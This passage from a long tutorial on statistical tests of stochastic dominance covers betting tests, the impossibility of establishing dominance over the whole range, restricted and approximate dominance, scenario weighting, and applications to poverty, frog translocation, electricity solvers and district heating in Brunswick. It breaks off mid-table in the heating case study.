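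Each test fails for a different reason. Y's higher mean comes from rare, very large outcomes, and the lowest 98% of Y's outcomes contribute as much to Y's mean as all of X's outcomes contribute to X's mean. The violation of "X dominates" is therefore less than 0.02 as a share of outcomes, which the Lorenz P-P test can hardly detect. The version that uses the area of violations did even worse, rejecting "X dominates" at most 1% of the time.

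The Barrett and Donald test, by contrast, measures amounts, and Y has infinite variance. A few huge observations raise its threshold so much that the test misses a violation of 0.08 at low outcomes. Infinite variance also breaks the assumptions of the Lorenz P-P test, so neither test's guarantees apply here.

### Betting on shortfalls

The sequential betting test from the previous section also extends to second-order dominance, as Arnold and colleagues show. The sceptic can bet on the difference between two shortfalls instead of on whether each outcome is below a level. If no outcome can be lower than L, and z is a target above L, each pair of observations can multiply the sceptic's wealth by

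1 + λ × [max(z − X, 0) − max(z − Y, 0)] / (z − L)

The stake λ is between 0 and 1. The shortfalls are never larger than z − L, so the sceptic can't lose more than the stake. If X dominates Y at second order, the expected factor is at most 1 for every z, so the error guarantee is the same as at first order. The outcomes need a lower bound, but they don't need an upper bound because the shortfall is zero for any outcome above the target.

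*Clustering based on Stochastic Dominance* (2026) applies bootstrap tests of first-, second- and third-order dominance to share returns. Its null hypothesis is that neither share dominates the other, but it resamples as if the two distributions were equal. It then treats a small p-value as evidence that one share dominates. The test statistic is the largest absolute difference between the two curves, which can also be large when they cross, so concluding dominance requires a separate check that the difference never changes sign.

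### Software

PySDTest, a package by Lee and Whang, runs most of these tests in Python, and a Stata command also gives access to them. The user supplies two samples and the order of dominance, and chooses among the Barrett and Donald bootstrap, a bootstrap for paired data, subsampling, the contact-set method and selective recentring. It also offers the numerical delta method, which approximates how small changes in the curves affect the statistic. The package doesn't include the Lorenz P-P test, but Lando and Legramanti have published R code for it.

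By default, PySDTest evaluates the curves at 100 equally spaced points and uses 200 bootstrap repetitions, which is few for estimating a p-value near 0.05. It also helps to try a method first on simulated data with a known answer. In the guide's example, with two samples of 500 drawn from the same normal distribution, four of the methods give p-values between 0.82 and 0.89, but the printed p-value for the numerical delta method is 0.0000.

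## Why these tests can reject dominance but not establish it

Most of the tests in the last two sections start from the claim that X dominates Y, so they can reject that claim but not establish it. To establish dominance, an analyst has to start from the claim that X does not dominate Y and reject that.

### Three possible conclusions

Davidson and Duclos (2008), in *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance*, explain the difference using options with only three possible outcomes. Suppose these are a poor, a fair and a good harvest. Both curves reach 1 at a good harvest, so X dominates Y if X's curve is no higher than Y's at the other two outcomes.

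Suppose that of 100 harvests of Y, 40 are poor, 30 fair and 30 good. The table shows three possible samples of 100 harvests of X, with the gaps F̂_Y − F̂_X between the empirical curves.

| X: poor, fair, good | Gap at poor | Gap at fair | Conclusion at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 30, 50 | 0.20 | 0.20 | X dominates Y |
| 20, 47, 33 | 0.20 | 0.03 | Undecided |
| 20, 70, 10 | 0.20 | −0.20 | X does not dominate Y |

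Each gap has a standard error of about 0.06. In the third row, one gap is more than three standard errors below zero, which is enough to reject dominance. Rejecting non-dominance is harder because every gap must be clearly positive, as in the first row. In the second row, X's sample dominates Y's, but the gap at a fair harvest is less than half a standard error above zero, so the analyst can reject neither dominance nor non-dominance.

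The one-sided KS test gives a p-value of 1 for the second row, the highest possible, but that doesn't prove dominance. If the true chance of a poor or fair harvest were 0.72 for X and 0.70 for Y, X would not dominate, but a gap of 0.03 or more in X's favour would still appear in over a fifth of samples.

Reading a large p-value as proof of dominance is a common mistake, which Álvarez-Esteban and colleagues call "simply wrong". According to del Barrio and colleagues, some researchers use this reasoning to conclude that a country's incomes have improved. Small samples make the mistake more likely. The new training programme discussed earlier doesn't dominate the old one, but with 100 athletes in each programme, the KS test rejects dominance less than 2% of the time.

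### Equality against dominance

Other tests take equality of the two distributions as the null hypothesis and dominance as the only alternative. Mann and Whitney's 1947 test, for example, compares every observation of X with every observation of Y and counts how often X is higher. Del Barrio and colleagues point out that such tests assume a new treatment can't make anything worse.

If the curves cross, neither equality nor dominance holds. An athlete from the new programme beats one from the old programme in about 57% of pairings, so with 200 athletes in each programme, the Mann-Whitney test rejects equality at the 5% level about 80% of the time. The rejection is correct, but it would be wrong to conclude that the new programme dominates. Comparing means can lead to the same mistake. Álvarez-Esteban and colleagues note that the mean can be significantly higher even when 40% of athletes do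 worse.

### Why no test can establish dominance over the whole range

Suppose the outcomes are continuous and a test of the null hypothesis that X does not dominate Y has a 5% level, so it rejects at most 5% of the time when the null is true. A useful test would reject much more often when X does dominate Y, but no test can.

Suppose X dominates Y, and let δ be a tiny probability, such as one in a million. Because Y is continuous, there is a level L that Y falls below with probability less than δ. If we change X so that it falls below L with probability δ and otherwise behaves as before, it no longer dominates Y, because it is now more likely than Y to fall below L.

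A sample of 1,000 observations of the changed X has a 99.9% chance of containing no changed outcome, so the test's chance of rejecting differs between the two versions of X by at most 0.1 percentage points. Since the test may reject at most 5% of the time for the changed X, it rejects at most 5.1% of the time for the original X, which does dominate. We can make δ as small as we like, so the limit for the original X is 5%.

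At the 5% level, no test of non-dominance detects dominance more often than one that ignores the data and rejects non-dominance at random 5% of the time. Berger proved this in 1988 for a single sample compared with a known distribution, and Álvarez-Esteban and colleagues note that it extends easily to two samples. The same argument applies to second-order dominance, because a slightly worse lower tail can rule that out too.

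Davidson and Duclos show that the problem arises at the smallest observation, which belongs to Y if X's sample dominates Y's and there are no ties. At that observation, Y's empirical curve is at 1/m, where m is the number of observations of Y, and X's is at 0. Dividing this gap by its estimated standard error gives √(m/(m − 1)), which is 1.005 for 100 observations. Rejecting non-dominance at the 5% level requires 1.645. The ratio stays close to 1 even if every observation of X is higher than every observation of Y, and more data bring it closer to 1.

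A test can establish dominance over the whole range if the outcomes are discrete and the extreme ones are common enough. In the harvest example, Y gives a poor harvest about 40% of the time, so no level L has the property used in the argument. Rounding continuous outcomes to a coarse grid also makes this possible, and Davidson and Duclos note that many researchers round this way, sometimes without acknowledging it. The finer the grid, the harder it is to reject non-dominance.

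### Dominance on an interval fixed in advance

One solution is to leave out the tails. X has restricted dominance over Y on an interval if its CDF is below Y's at every outcome in that interval. X is then preferred by anyone who prefers more to less within the interval but regards all outcomes below it as equally bad and all outcomes above it as equally good.

To test for this, the analyst computes the following t statistic for every x in the interval, where n and m are the numbers of observations of X and Y:

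t(x) = [F̂_Y(x) − F̂_X(x)] / √( F̂_X(x)(1 − F̂_X(x))/n + F̂_Y(x)(1 − F̂_Y(x))/m )

Kaur, Prakasa Rao and Singh proposed the test in 1994. It rejects non-dominance at the 5% level if the smallest t in the interval is above 1.645. In the first row of the harvest table, the two t values are 3.16 and 2.95, so the test rejects non-dominance.

The test checks many outcomes but needs no Bonferroni correction. If X does not dominate Y on the interval, X's curve is at least as high as Y's at some outcome x₀. In large samples, t(x₀) exceeds 1.645 at most 5% of the time. The smallest t can't be larger than t(x₀), so it also exceeds 1.645 at most 5% of the time.

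In this test, curves that merely touch count as non-dominance. Option A dominates B, but their curves are equal at 2, 4, 6 and 8, so the test would almost never confirm dominance on an interval that includes any of these outcomes, however large the samples.

Davidson and Duclos also developed a version based on empirical likelihood, a method that assigns a probability to each observation. Without restrictions, the data are most likely when all observations in a sample have equal probabilities. The method then finds the probabilities that make the data as likely as possible while forcing the two curves to touch somewhere in the interval. The more this restriction reduces the likelihood, the stronger the evidence for dominance.

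In the first row of the harvest table, making the curves touch at a fair harvest reduces the likelihood least. The sample curves there are at 0.5 for X and 0.7 for Y, and the method moves both to 0.6, the share of poor or fair harvests in the pooled data. This raises the probability of each of X's 50 poor or fair harvests from 0.01 to 0.012 and lowers that of each of its good harvests to 0.008. The square root of the likelihood-ratio statistic is 2.90, almost the same as the smallest t.

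The adjusted probabilities also give a better threshold than 1.645. They describe two distributions that only just fail dominance, so the analyst can draw new samples from them and see how often the statistic exceeds its observed value.

Davidson and Duclos tested both thresholds by simulation. One option was uniform between 0 and 1, and the other was better everywhere except at 0.5, where the curves touched. This point was inside the tested interval, 0.1 to 0.9, so non-dominance was true and a 5% test should have rejected it about 5% of the time. The second sample was always somewhat less than three-quarters the size of the first.

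| Observations in the first sample | Rejections with the threshold 1.645 | Rejections with resampling |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| 64 | 0.9% | 3.3% |
| 128 | 2.1% | 4.9% |
| 256 | 3.3% | 5.3% |
| 1,024 | 4.2% | 5.1% |

The resampling threshold is accurate from about 100 observations, but the test still misses most cases of true dominance in small samples. When the better option's curve was lowered in the middle so that it clearly dominated, the resampling test detected the dominance only about 14% of the time with samples of 64 and 43. When the two curves were closer together, the test needed between 256 and 512 observations for similar power.

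### Poverty in five countries

Davidson and Duclos applied the tests to after-tax household incomes in five countries around the year 2000, adjusted for household size and converted to US dollars. At the 5% level, the resampling test showed that the British distribution dominated the American one between $1,550 and $5,680 a year. Using the threshold of 1.645 instead lowered the upper limit to $5,577. For any poverty line in this range, a smaller share of people was poor in Britain than in the United States. Even with samples of about 25,000 for Britain and 49,600 for the United States, the test could not establish dominance at the lowest incomes.

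Germany dominated the United States from about $1,500 to $6,750. The Dutch and American curves were so close between about $4,800 and $10,000 that the test could not reject non-dominance for much of the range. Davidson and Duclos did not account for the surveys' complex sampling design, so their p-values may understate the uncertainty.

The lower end of such a range can be chosen from the data. With the upper end fixed, the analyst finds the smallest lower end at which the test still rejects non-dominance, which Davidson and Duclos compare to the limit of a confidence interval. The error guarantee still holds, because the range can include an income where the first country is not better only if t exceeds 1.645 at that income.

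### Showing that a departure is small

An analyst can also choose a measure of departure from dominance and test whether it is below some tolerance, instead of excluding the tails. The null hypothesis is then that the departure is at least as large as the tolerance, so rejecting it establishes that X is close to dominating Y.

Take the one-sided KS distance of X over Y with a tolerance of 0.05. If the true distance is at least 0.05, there is some outcome where X's curve is at least 0.05 above Y's. The sample distance D⁺ can't be smaller than the sample gap at that outcome. With n independent observations of each option, that gap has a standard error of at most 0.71/√n. The analyst can therefore reject a distance of 0.05 or more at the 5% level if

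D⁺ < 0.05 − 1.645 × 0.71/√n

With fewer than about 540 observations of each option, this cautious version of the test cannot show that the distance is below 0.05, even if the sample distance is zero. For the pair of normal distributions discussed earlier, whose true distance is 0.015, it would need between 1,500 and 2,000 observations of each option to have an 80% chance of showing this. Del Barrio and colleagues describe the large-sample theory behind sharper versions, and refer to *A contamination model for approximate stochastic order* (2014) for details.

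Del Barrio and colleagues develop a similar test for the share of quantiles that are out of order and apply it to the incomes of Spanish households. Between the 2004 and 2008 surveys, each with at least 13,000 households, incomes fell at an estimated 1.3% of ranks, with a 95% upper bound of 1.9%. Between 2008 and 2012, after the financial crisis, incomes fell at 88% of ranks.

This test is less reliable when the curves are close together or the tails are thick. For the 2007 and 2011 surveys, the estimated share was 16%, but the upper bound was 33%. In simulations with a very thick-tailed distribution and a true share equal to the tolerance of 0.05, the nominal 5% test rejected 13% to 17% of the time.

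Baíllo and colleagues use the bootstrap for the violation ratio. They draw 2,000 new pairs of samples from the original data, calculate the ratio for each pair and take the 95th percentile as an upper confidence bound for the true ratio. If this bound is below the tolerance, they conclude that X almost dominates Y. The ordinary bootstrap fails if the two curves coincide over a range of outcomes, so in that case they use a modified version that estimates where the curves coincide.

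They compared the hourly wages of 9,249 men and 6,100 women in Spain who were aged 20 to 29 and worked full time in 2018. The men's curve was below the women's except at the lowest wages and near the 90th percentile. The estimated violation ratio was 0.0007, with an upper bound of 0.047. At that upper bound, Leshno and Levy's result implies that the men's distribution is better for anyone who never values one extra euro more than about 20 times as much as another.

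The impossibility argument still limits tests of the violation ratio if outcomes are unbounded. If X's outcome is changed with a probability of one in a million, the KS distance changes by at most one in a million. But if the new outcome is a large enough loss, the violation ratio can rise from near 0 to near 1, and a sample of 1,000 would almost certainly not show the change. The bootstrap test's error rate is correct for any given pair of distributions once the samples are large enough, but no single sample size is large enough for every pair. A known limit on the size of possible losses and gains reduces this problem.

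### Who sets the interval or the tolerance

The data can't determine the interval or the tolerance, because both depend on which violations matter to the people affected by the decision. Davidson and Duclos justify an interval with an ethical argument about poverty. The economist Amartya Sen argued that escaping poverty has an absolute requirement, such as being able to avoid shame. One can argue that everyone whose income is too low to meet this requirement is in equally serious difficulty, so their exact incomes don't matter. Davidson and Duclos accept that ignoring differences among the very poorest is controversial, but consider it unavoidable when the data contain so little information about them.

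Their choice of interval shows how hard it is to keep the judgement separate from the data. They chose $1,500 to $7,500 as a reasonable range of poverty lines, but they also remark that they could begin to rank Britain and the United States at $1,500. An interval chosen partly because the test succeeds there supports a policy less strongly than one set beforehand.

Leaving out the lower tail is harder to defend when it contains floods, bankruptcies or building failures, since these may be the main reason for the analysis. Restricted dominance does not limit how bad the excluded outcomes can be. An option with a 4% chance of ruin can still pass with a KS tolerance of 0.05, and under the violation ratio a large enough gain elsewhere can offset a disaster.

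A decision maker can choose a tolerance by the loss of utility it allows. A KS tolerance of 0.05, for example, limits anyone's possible loss from choosing X to 5% of the utility difference between the best and worst outcomes. An analyst can also report the upper confidence bound, so that readers can apply their own tolerances.

### Establishing dominance while the data arrive

Companies that test a new web page against the current one want to know whether the new page is definitely better, and to stop the test as soon as they know. Arnold and colleagues consider this problem at the end of their 2026 paper on betting tests. The sceptic now bets against the claim that X does not dominate Y.

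They show that no single bet can work against every kind of dominance. Suppose Y gives 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼, and consider three options:

| Option | Chance of 1 | Chance of 2 | Chance of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Q | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| A coin toss between P and Q | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Y does not dominate P, because Y sometimes gives 1 and P never does. Y does not dominate Q either, because Q has a better chance of giving 3. But Y does dominate the coin toss between P and Q. A valid bet against non-dominance can't make money on average when the alternative to Y is P or when it is Q. Its average result against the coin toss is the average of those two results, so it can't make money on average there either, even though Y dominates the coin toss.

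If there are finitely many outcomes, the sceptic can play a separate game at each outcome except the highest, betting that X's curve is lower there. The analyst concludes that X dominates Y once the sceptic's smallest wealth across these games reaches 20. If X does not dominate Y, one of the games is unfavourable, and the sceptic's wealth in that game reaches 20 at most 5% of the time.

The game with the smallest gap determines how long this takes. If the sceptic wins 30% of the rounds at some outcome and loses 25%, a gap of 0.05, wealth growing at its long-run rate takes about 1,300 pairs of observations to reach 20, even with the best stake. If the sceptic wins 30% and loses only 10%, it takes 57 pairs. Arnold and colleagues prove that no other valid method accumulates evidence noticeably faster in the long run, provided the gap at every outcome is at least some fixed amount.

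One method for continuous outcomes combines a restricted interval with a minimum gap between the curves. The analyst draws a confidence band around each curve, using bands that remain valid however often the data are checked, and concludes that X dominates on the interval once the bands no longer overlap there. Arnold and colleagues say that finding powerful tests of this kind for relaxed forms of dominance, such as almost dominance, is an open problem.

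## Comparing options across scenarios without agreed probabilities

The methods described so far need one probability distribution for each option. Planners often lack one because the outcome depends on events whose chances nobody can agree on, such as a government introducing a carbon tax within twenty years. Many planners, including those who compared district heating designs for Brunswick, therefore describe several possible futures, or scenarios, without assigning them probabilities.

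### Two layers of uncertainty

Suppose an engineer compares two heating systems under two scenarios, one with a carbon tax and one without. Fuel prices, winter temperatures and building costs are uncertain in both scenarios, so the engineer gives them probability distributions, draws a thousand combinations of values and runs the model on each. This produces four CDFs, one for each system in each scenario, but doesn't show how likely the tax is.

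Pooling all the runs for each system into one curve gives the two scenarios equal weight only because the engineer ran the model equally often in each. Another thousand runs of the tax scenario would raise its weight from a half to two-thirds, even if nobody had learned anything new about the tax.

It is better to leave the weights open. If scenario s has weight w_s, the weights add up to 1, and F_{X,s} is the CDF of X in scenario s, then the overall CDF of X is

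F_X(x) = Σ_s w_s F_{X,s}(x)

### Dominance in every scenario

If X dominates Y in every scenario, X dominates Y whatever the weights. At each outcome x, the gap between the overall curves is

F_Y(x) − F_X(x) = Σ_s w_s [F_{Y,s}(x) − F_{X,s}(x)]

The weights are never negative, and neither are the brackets if X dominates in every scenario, so the sum can't be negative. The same proof works at second order, because the overall expected shortfall is also a weighted average of the expected shortfalls in the scenarios.

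The converse also holds at both orders. If X dominates Y under every weighting, it dominates when one scenario has all the weight, so it dominates in each scenario. This is still true if every scenario must have a positive weight, because if X's curve were above Y's at some outcome in one scenario, it would still be above when that scenario's weight was close enough to 1.

If X dominates in every scenario, people can therefore agree to choose it although they disagree about both the future and the value of outcomes. This holds even if their utility functions change with the scenario. An extra million might be worth more to a town in a recession than in a boom, but X would still give the town at least as high an expected utility as the alternative in each.

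The result extends to people who avoid risk over gains and seek it over losses. *Optimization models for cumulative prospect theory under incomplete preference information* (Xu and Liesiö, 2025) uses a condition from 1998 for this group. X dominates Y for all of them if the area under X's CDF between any loss and any gain is no larger than the area under Y's. A coin toss between losing 4 and losing nothing then dominates a sure loss of 2, the reverse of the second-order ranking. These areas are also weighted averages over the scenarios, so the same proof applies.

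Comparing options scenario by scenario assumes that the choice doesn't affect which scenario occurs. Suppose option J yields 2 in scenario 1 and 10 in scenario 2, while option K yields 1 and 9. J is better in both scenarios. But if choosing J brings about scenario 1 and choosing K brings about scenario 2, J yields 2 and K yields 9. For example, a city that builds a gas network might make a carbon tax less likely, because more of its residents would vote against one.

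Each scenario needs its own statistical test. To reject the claim that X dominates in all three scenarios, an analyst can apply the Bonferroni correction and test each scenario at the 5%/3 level. With 1,000 runs of each option per scenario, this raises the threshold for the one-sided KS distance from 0.055 to 0.064. As in the test for restricted dominance, establishing dominance in all three scenarios needs no correction, because the analyst must reject non-dominance in each of them.

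### A ranking that depends on the weights

Options G and H each have two equally likely outcomes in each scenario:

| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|
| G | 2 or 4 | 0 or 3 |
| H | 1 or 3 | 2 or 4 |

G dominates H in scenario 1, and H dominates G in scenario 2. If scenario 1 has weight w, the overall curves are:

| Outcome x | G | H |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1 − w)/2 | 0 |
| 1 | (1 − w)/2 | w/2 |
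| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1 − w/2 | (1 + w)/2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |

H dominates if its curve is never above G's. At an outcome of 1 this requires w/2 ≤ (1 − w)/2, so w must be at most ½, and the condition at 3 is the same. G can dominate only if its curve, like H's, is 0 at an outcome of 0, which requires w = 1. So H dominates for w up to ½, neither dominates for w between ½ and 1, and G dominates only when scenario 1 is certain.

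The result is lopsided because only G can pay 0. Any weight on scenario 2 gives G a chance of an outcome worse than any of H's, which prevents G from dominating H at either first or second order. Second-order dominance does extend the range over which H dominates to w = 0.6, where the means, 1.5 + 1.5w for G and 3 − w for H, are equal.

With equal weights on the scenarios, G pays 0, 2, 3 or 4 and H pays 1, 2, 3 or 4, each with probability ¼. An analyst who pooled equal numbers of runs from each scenario would report that H dominates, and readers would not learn that everyone prefers G in scenario 1.

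Reporting the range of weights avoids this. With two scenarios, the gap at each outcome is linear in w, so the condition at that outcome can rule out only weights on one side of a single cut-off. The weights that satisfy all the conditions therefore form a single interval. Readers can then ask whether they believe scenario 1 is no more likely than scenario 2, which is easier than agreeing on an exact probability.

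### Partly known weights

People may know something about the scenario probabilities without knowing them exactly. For this case, Liesiö, Xu and Kuosmanen (2020), in *Portfolio Diversification based on Stochastic Dominance under Incomplete Probability Information*, define X as dominating Y over a set of possible probabilities if X dominates Y for every choice of probabilities in the set. Enlarging the set can remove rankings but never add them.

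An analyst needs to check only the corners of the set, the weightings that are not averages of others in it, even if the set contains infinitely many weightings. The gap between the curves at any outcome is a linear function of the weights, so it is smallest at a corner. If the gap isn't negative at any corner, it isn't negative anywhere in the set. The table gives the corners for three scenarios.

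| What people know | Weightings to check |
|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) |
| The order from most to least likely | (1, 0, 0), (½, ½, 0) and (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) |
| Each scenario is at least 20% likely | (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) |

The first row is the weighting theorem and its converse. If several experts each propose a weighting and X dominates under every one, X also dominates under any average of those weightings, so the experts don't need to agree on one.

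Liesiö and colleagues applied the idea to American shares. Investors often assume that a future day is equally likely to resemble any day of the past year. The researchers instead required only that each past day have at least a given share of that equal probability. If each of 250 trading days must keep at least 90% of its equal probability, the remaining 10% of the total can be distributed in any way, even entirely to a single terrible day.

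For each month from 1928 to 2015, researchers searched the previous twelve months of returns on 49 industries for the mix with the highest average return that dominated the whole market at second order for every probability in the set. The search only has to compare the two shortfall curves at the market's own returns, which makes it a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, with about 125,000 inequalities for 250 days and 250 corners of the set. The researchers then checked whether the chosen mix also dominated the market during the following month.

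| Minimum share of the equal probability | Months in which the mix dominated the market | Average yearly return above the market | Standard deviation of that excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 14.2% | 6.1% | 15.4% |
| 96% | 25.4% | 5.4% | 11.7% |
| 90% | 31.8% | 4.1% | 7.1% |

Allowing for more uncertainty made dominance last more often but lowered returns by about two percentage points a year. Dominance still failed to last in more than two-thirds of the months. The mixes also included about 14 industries on average instead of 5. The improvement in how often dominance lasted was smaller when the researchers gave recent days more weight (20.8% of months) or let the number of past days vary (20.3%).

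They tested the rankings with Russell Davidson's 2009 test of non-dominance. The median p-value fell from 0.18 with equal probabilities to 0.07 with the largest set, still above 5%. Because returns are continuous, the test can't establish dominance at the extremes.

### Comparing two sets of distributions

The weighting theorem uses the fact that both options face the same scenario. Montes, Miranda and Montes, in *Stochastic dominance with imprecise information*, compare options without this link. Each option has a set of possible distributions, and they give six ways in which the set for X can be better than the set for Y:

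1. Every distribution of X dominates every distribution of Y.
2. Some distribution of X dominates every distribution of Y.
3. Every distribution of Y is dominated by some distribution of X.
4. Some distribution of X dominates some distribution of Y.
5. Some distribution of Y is dominated by every distribution of X.
6. Every distribution of X dominates some distribution of Y.

Definitions 2 and 3 compare the best cases of the two options, and definitions 5 and 6 compare the worst cases. Definition 4 is too weak to be transitive, so it can't rank a list of options.

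These definitions can't replace a comparison within scenarios. J pays 2 in scenario 1 and 10 in scenario 2, while K pays 1 and 9. J satisfies every definition against K except the first, which fails because J's 2 is less than K's 9. Suppose option L pays 9 in scenario 1 and 1 in scenario 2. L has the same set of distributions as K, so J satisfies the same five definitions against L. But J beats K in both scenarios, whereas L beats J by 9 to 2 in scenario 1. A method that uses only the options' sets of distributions can't distinguish K from L.

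Definition 1 is useful when the choice might affect which scenario occurs. Whatever weights apply to each option, X's overall curve is never above the highest of its scenario curves, and Y's is never below the lowest of its own. If X satisfies definition 1 against Y, it therefore dominates Y even if choosing X changes the weights. The earlier example implies that J fails this condition against K.

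Montes and colleagues also study probability boxes, which describe a set of distributions by its lower and upper bounds at each outcome. A box is easy to draw but can contain distributions that no weighting of the scenarios produces. For example, the box around G's two scenario curves includes a distribution with a 50% chance of 0 and a 50% chance of 4. Only putting all the weight on scenario 2 gives a 50% chance of 0, but G never pays 4 in that scenario.

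Sets of distributions with no link between their members are better suited to other problems. For example, Montes and colleagues apply their definitions to income inequality by comparing the Lorenz curves of countries grouped by region.

### Worst-case and regret rules

When dominance does not rank the options, a decision maker can choose without weighting the scenarios by using more information about preferences. In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for a worst-case rule, which values an option by its lowest expected utility over a set of probabilities. The proof in *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst* (2024) uses this result and the corresponding one for the highest expected utility.

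A regret rule measures how far each option falls short of the best option in each scenario, and chooses the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. The table applies both rules for someone who considers only average outcomes. It adds an option T, which pays 5 in scenario 1 and nothing in scenario 2.

| | Mean in scenario 1 | Mean in scenario 2 | Worst case | Largest regret without T | Largest regret with T |
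|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| H | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| T | 5 | 0 | 0 | – | 3 |

The worst-case rule chooses H whether or not T is available. The regret rule chooses H when only G and H are available but G when T is also available, even though it doesn't choose T. An analyst who uses regret must therefore decide carefully which options to include. Dominance between G and H doesn't depend on what other options are available.

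Ranking options by worst-case expected utility or by largest regret never places an option above one that dominates it in every scenario. The dominant option has at least as high an expected utility in each scenario, so its worst case is no lower and its largest regret is no higher. But both rules require a specific utility function, so two people using the same rule may choose differently if their utility functions differ.

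The worst-case rule also ignores any advantage outside the worst scenario. An option that pays 1.9 in scenario 2 and a million in scenario 1 would rank below H. Narrowing the set of weights reduces this problem. If w lies between 0.5 and 0.9, the lowest mean is 2.25 for G and 2.1 for H, so G ranks above H. But G reaches its lowest mean at w = 0.5 and H at w = 0.9, so the rule compares the two options under different scenario weights. If w were 0.5, everyone who prefers more to less would choose H.

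One argument for the rule is that it rewards hedging. Someone who tosses a coin to choose between G and H can expect 2.5 in scenario 1 and 2.25 in scenario 2, and the lower of these is higher than the worst-case expectation from either option alone. A person who maximises expected utility with fixed weights never gains by tossing a coin.

### Returning frogs to Idaho

The northern leopard frog has disappeared from northern Idaho. In *Using Decision Analysis to Determine the Feasibility of a Conservation Translocation*, a team working with the state's Department of Fish and Game compared four plans. The largest was to release 18,000 tadpoles a year for ten years and restore seasonal wetlands. The others were to release 9,000 a year for five years, to release 2,500 a year for two years, and to do nothing.

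The team separated uncertainty about quantities such as tadpole survival from the chance variation between simulations that used the same values. Experts gave a probability distribution for each unknown quantity. The model drew one value from each distribution, simulated 50 years repeatedly with those values, and recorded the share of simulations in which frogs survived. It then repeated the process with new values. Each set of values therefore produced one chance of survival, and the curves show how this chance varied between sets.

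The largest plan dominated the others at first order. The team read this from plotted curves without running a statistical test. They plotted the probability of exceeding each level, 1 − F(x), because they found it more intuitive than F(x). On these plots, a higher curve is better. Under the largest plan, the mean chance of survival was 40%, but most draws gave either less than 5% or more than 95%.

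The team took dominance to mean that risk attitudes don't matter here. Even without dominance, they wouldn't matter for an expected-utility maximiser who cares only whether the frogs survive, because survival is a yes-or-no outcome and only its mean probability counts. The rest of the curve matters to people who treat doubt about the model's inputs differently from ordinary chance. It also shows how research could help, since learning which of the two groups of draws is closer to the truth would probably change the decision.

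Dominance on survival doesn't settle the choice between the plans either, because the team left out costs, and the largest plan would release 180,000 tadpoles, compared with 45,000 for the next largest. The experts also had to give probabilities to two competing models of how far young frogs travel. By the weighting theorem, those probabilities don't matter if the largest plan's curve is better under each model separately.

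The frog study cites a 2016 paper by Canessa and colleagues, *Stochastic dominance to account for uncertainty and risk in conservation decisions*, as an earlier example from conservation. It also refers to that paper for higher orders of dominance.

### Choosing a solver for electricity networks

Electricity companies can reduce losses by opening and closing switches in their networks. There are often too many possible configurations to check, so engineers use search programs with random steps, which can give a different answer each time. Chicco and Mazza (2018), in *Heuristic Optimization of Electrical Energy Systems*, extend their 2017 method for comparing such programs and criticise the usual practice of ranking them by their best or average result.

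They run each program many times and plot the CDF of its losses. Lower losses are better, so a higher curve dominates a lower one. They combine the best results from all the programs into a reference curve that dominates every program's curve. A program's score is 1/(1 + a), where a is the area between its curve and the reference curve.

On a network with 70 nodes, where the best of the 407,924 configurations was known, simulated annealing and particle swarm optimisation found it in all 100 runs, but the third program, a genetic algorithm, did not. On a real network with 207 nodes and about 152 million configurations, simulated annealing scored highest, but its worst result was worse than the worst from particle swarm optimisation. Their curves therefore cross, and neither program dominates the other. Chicco and Mazza plotted the curves and calculated the scores, but did not test for dominance.

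The reference curve stays on the same side of every program's curve, so the area between them equals the difference between their means. The score therefore ranks the programs by average loss, one of the indicators that Chicco and Mazza consider too weak. Reporting the one-sided KS distances in both directions would have shown the crossing.

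## A worked case: choosing a district heating design in Brunswick

In *Comparing district heating options under uncertainty using stochastic ordering*, Volodina, Wheatcroft and Wynn (2022) went further than Chicco and Mazza by measuring and testing the gaps between distribution curves for a planning decision, the choice of a heating system for a new housing district in the German city of Brunswick. The results below come from the October 2021 revision of their 2020 preprint on the project, *Cheap, robust and low carbon*, and may differ in detail from the journal's tables.

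Their aim was partly commercial. Investors had told them that they had money for heat recovery projects but found the developers' risk analysis unconvincing.

### Three designs and three scenarios

A district heating network carries heat from a central source to buildings through insulated pipes. Brunswick's network serves 45% of the city's residents from a gas-fired plant that produces heat and electricity together. The new district has 400 homes and lies near a data centre. The data centre's waste heat is too cool for the network, but an electric heat pump can raise its temperature.

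The three designs differ in how they meet baseload demand, such as hot water all year, and seasonal demand, mostly winter heating.

| Design | Baseload demand | Seasonal demand |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Gas | Gas-fired plant | Gas-fired plant |
| 2. Mix | Heat pump | Gas-fired plant |
| 3. Heat pump | Heat pump | Heat pump with a small heat store |

The real project resembles the mix. The model is only loosely based on it, and the operators did not use the results.

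The scenarios combine climate policy, heat demand and energy prices.

| | Market | Neutral | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge per tonne of CO₂ | None | €40 | €100 |
| Heat demand | Grows 1% a year | Close to projections | Falls 1% a year |
| Gas price | Falls | Close to projections | Rises |
| Electricity price | Rises | Close to projections | Falls |

Within each scenario, Volodina and colleagues gave each of four inputs a low, a medium and a high value and ran every combination once. This makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 runs per design and scenario, or 729 in all. One input was the discount rate (2%, 5% or 8%), which determines how much less a cost counts the further it lies in the future. Another was equipment efficiency. The heat pump, for example, delivers 3, 3.6 or 5 units of heat per unit of electricity.

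For each run, the planning program OSeMOSYS found the cheapest way to meet the heat demand over 20 years, roughly the lifetime of a heat pump. The two outcomes were net present cost, which is the total cost after discounting, and greenhouse gas emissions.

### Costs and emissions

Less is better for both outcomes, so the better design has the higher CDF. Volodina and colleagues use the usual definition of dominance in their results, so the more expensive design dominates. In the introduction to their 2020 preprint, they use the word in the opposite sense, for the design less likely to exceed any given cost. The table therefore lists the cheaper design in each pair rather than the dominant one, with the KS distance between the two cost curves.

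| Pair | Market | Neutral | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas and mix | Gas, 1 | Gas, 0.37 | Mix, 0.48 |
| Gas and heat pump | Gas, 1 | Gas, 0.41 | Heat pump, 0.57 |
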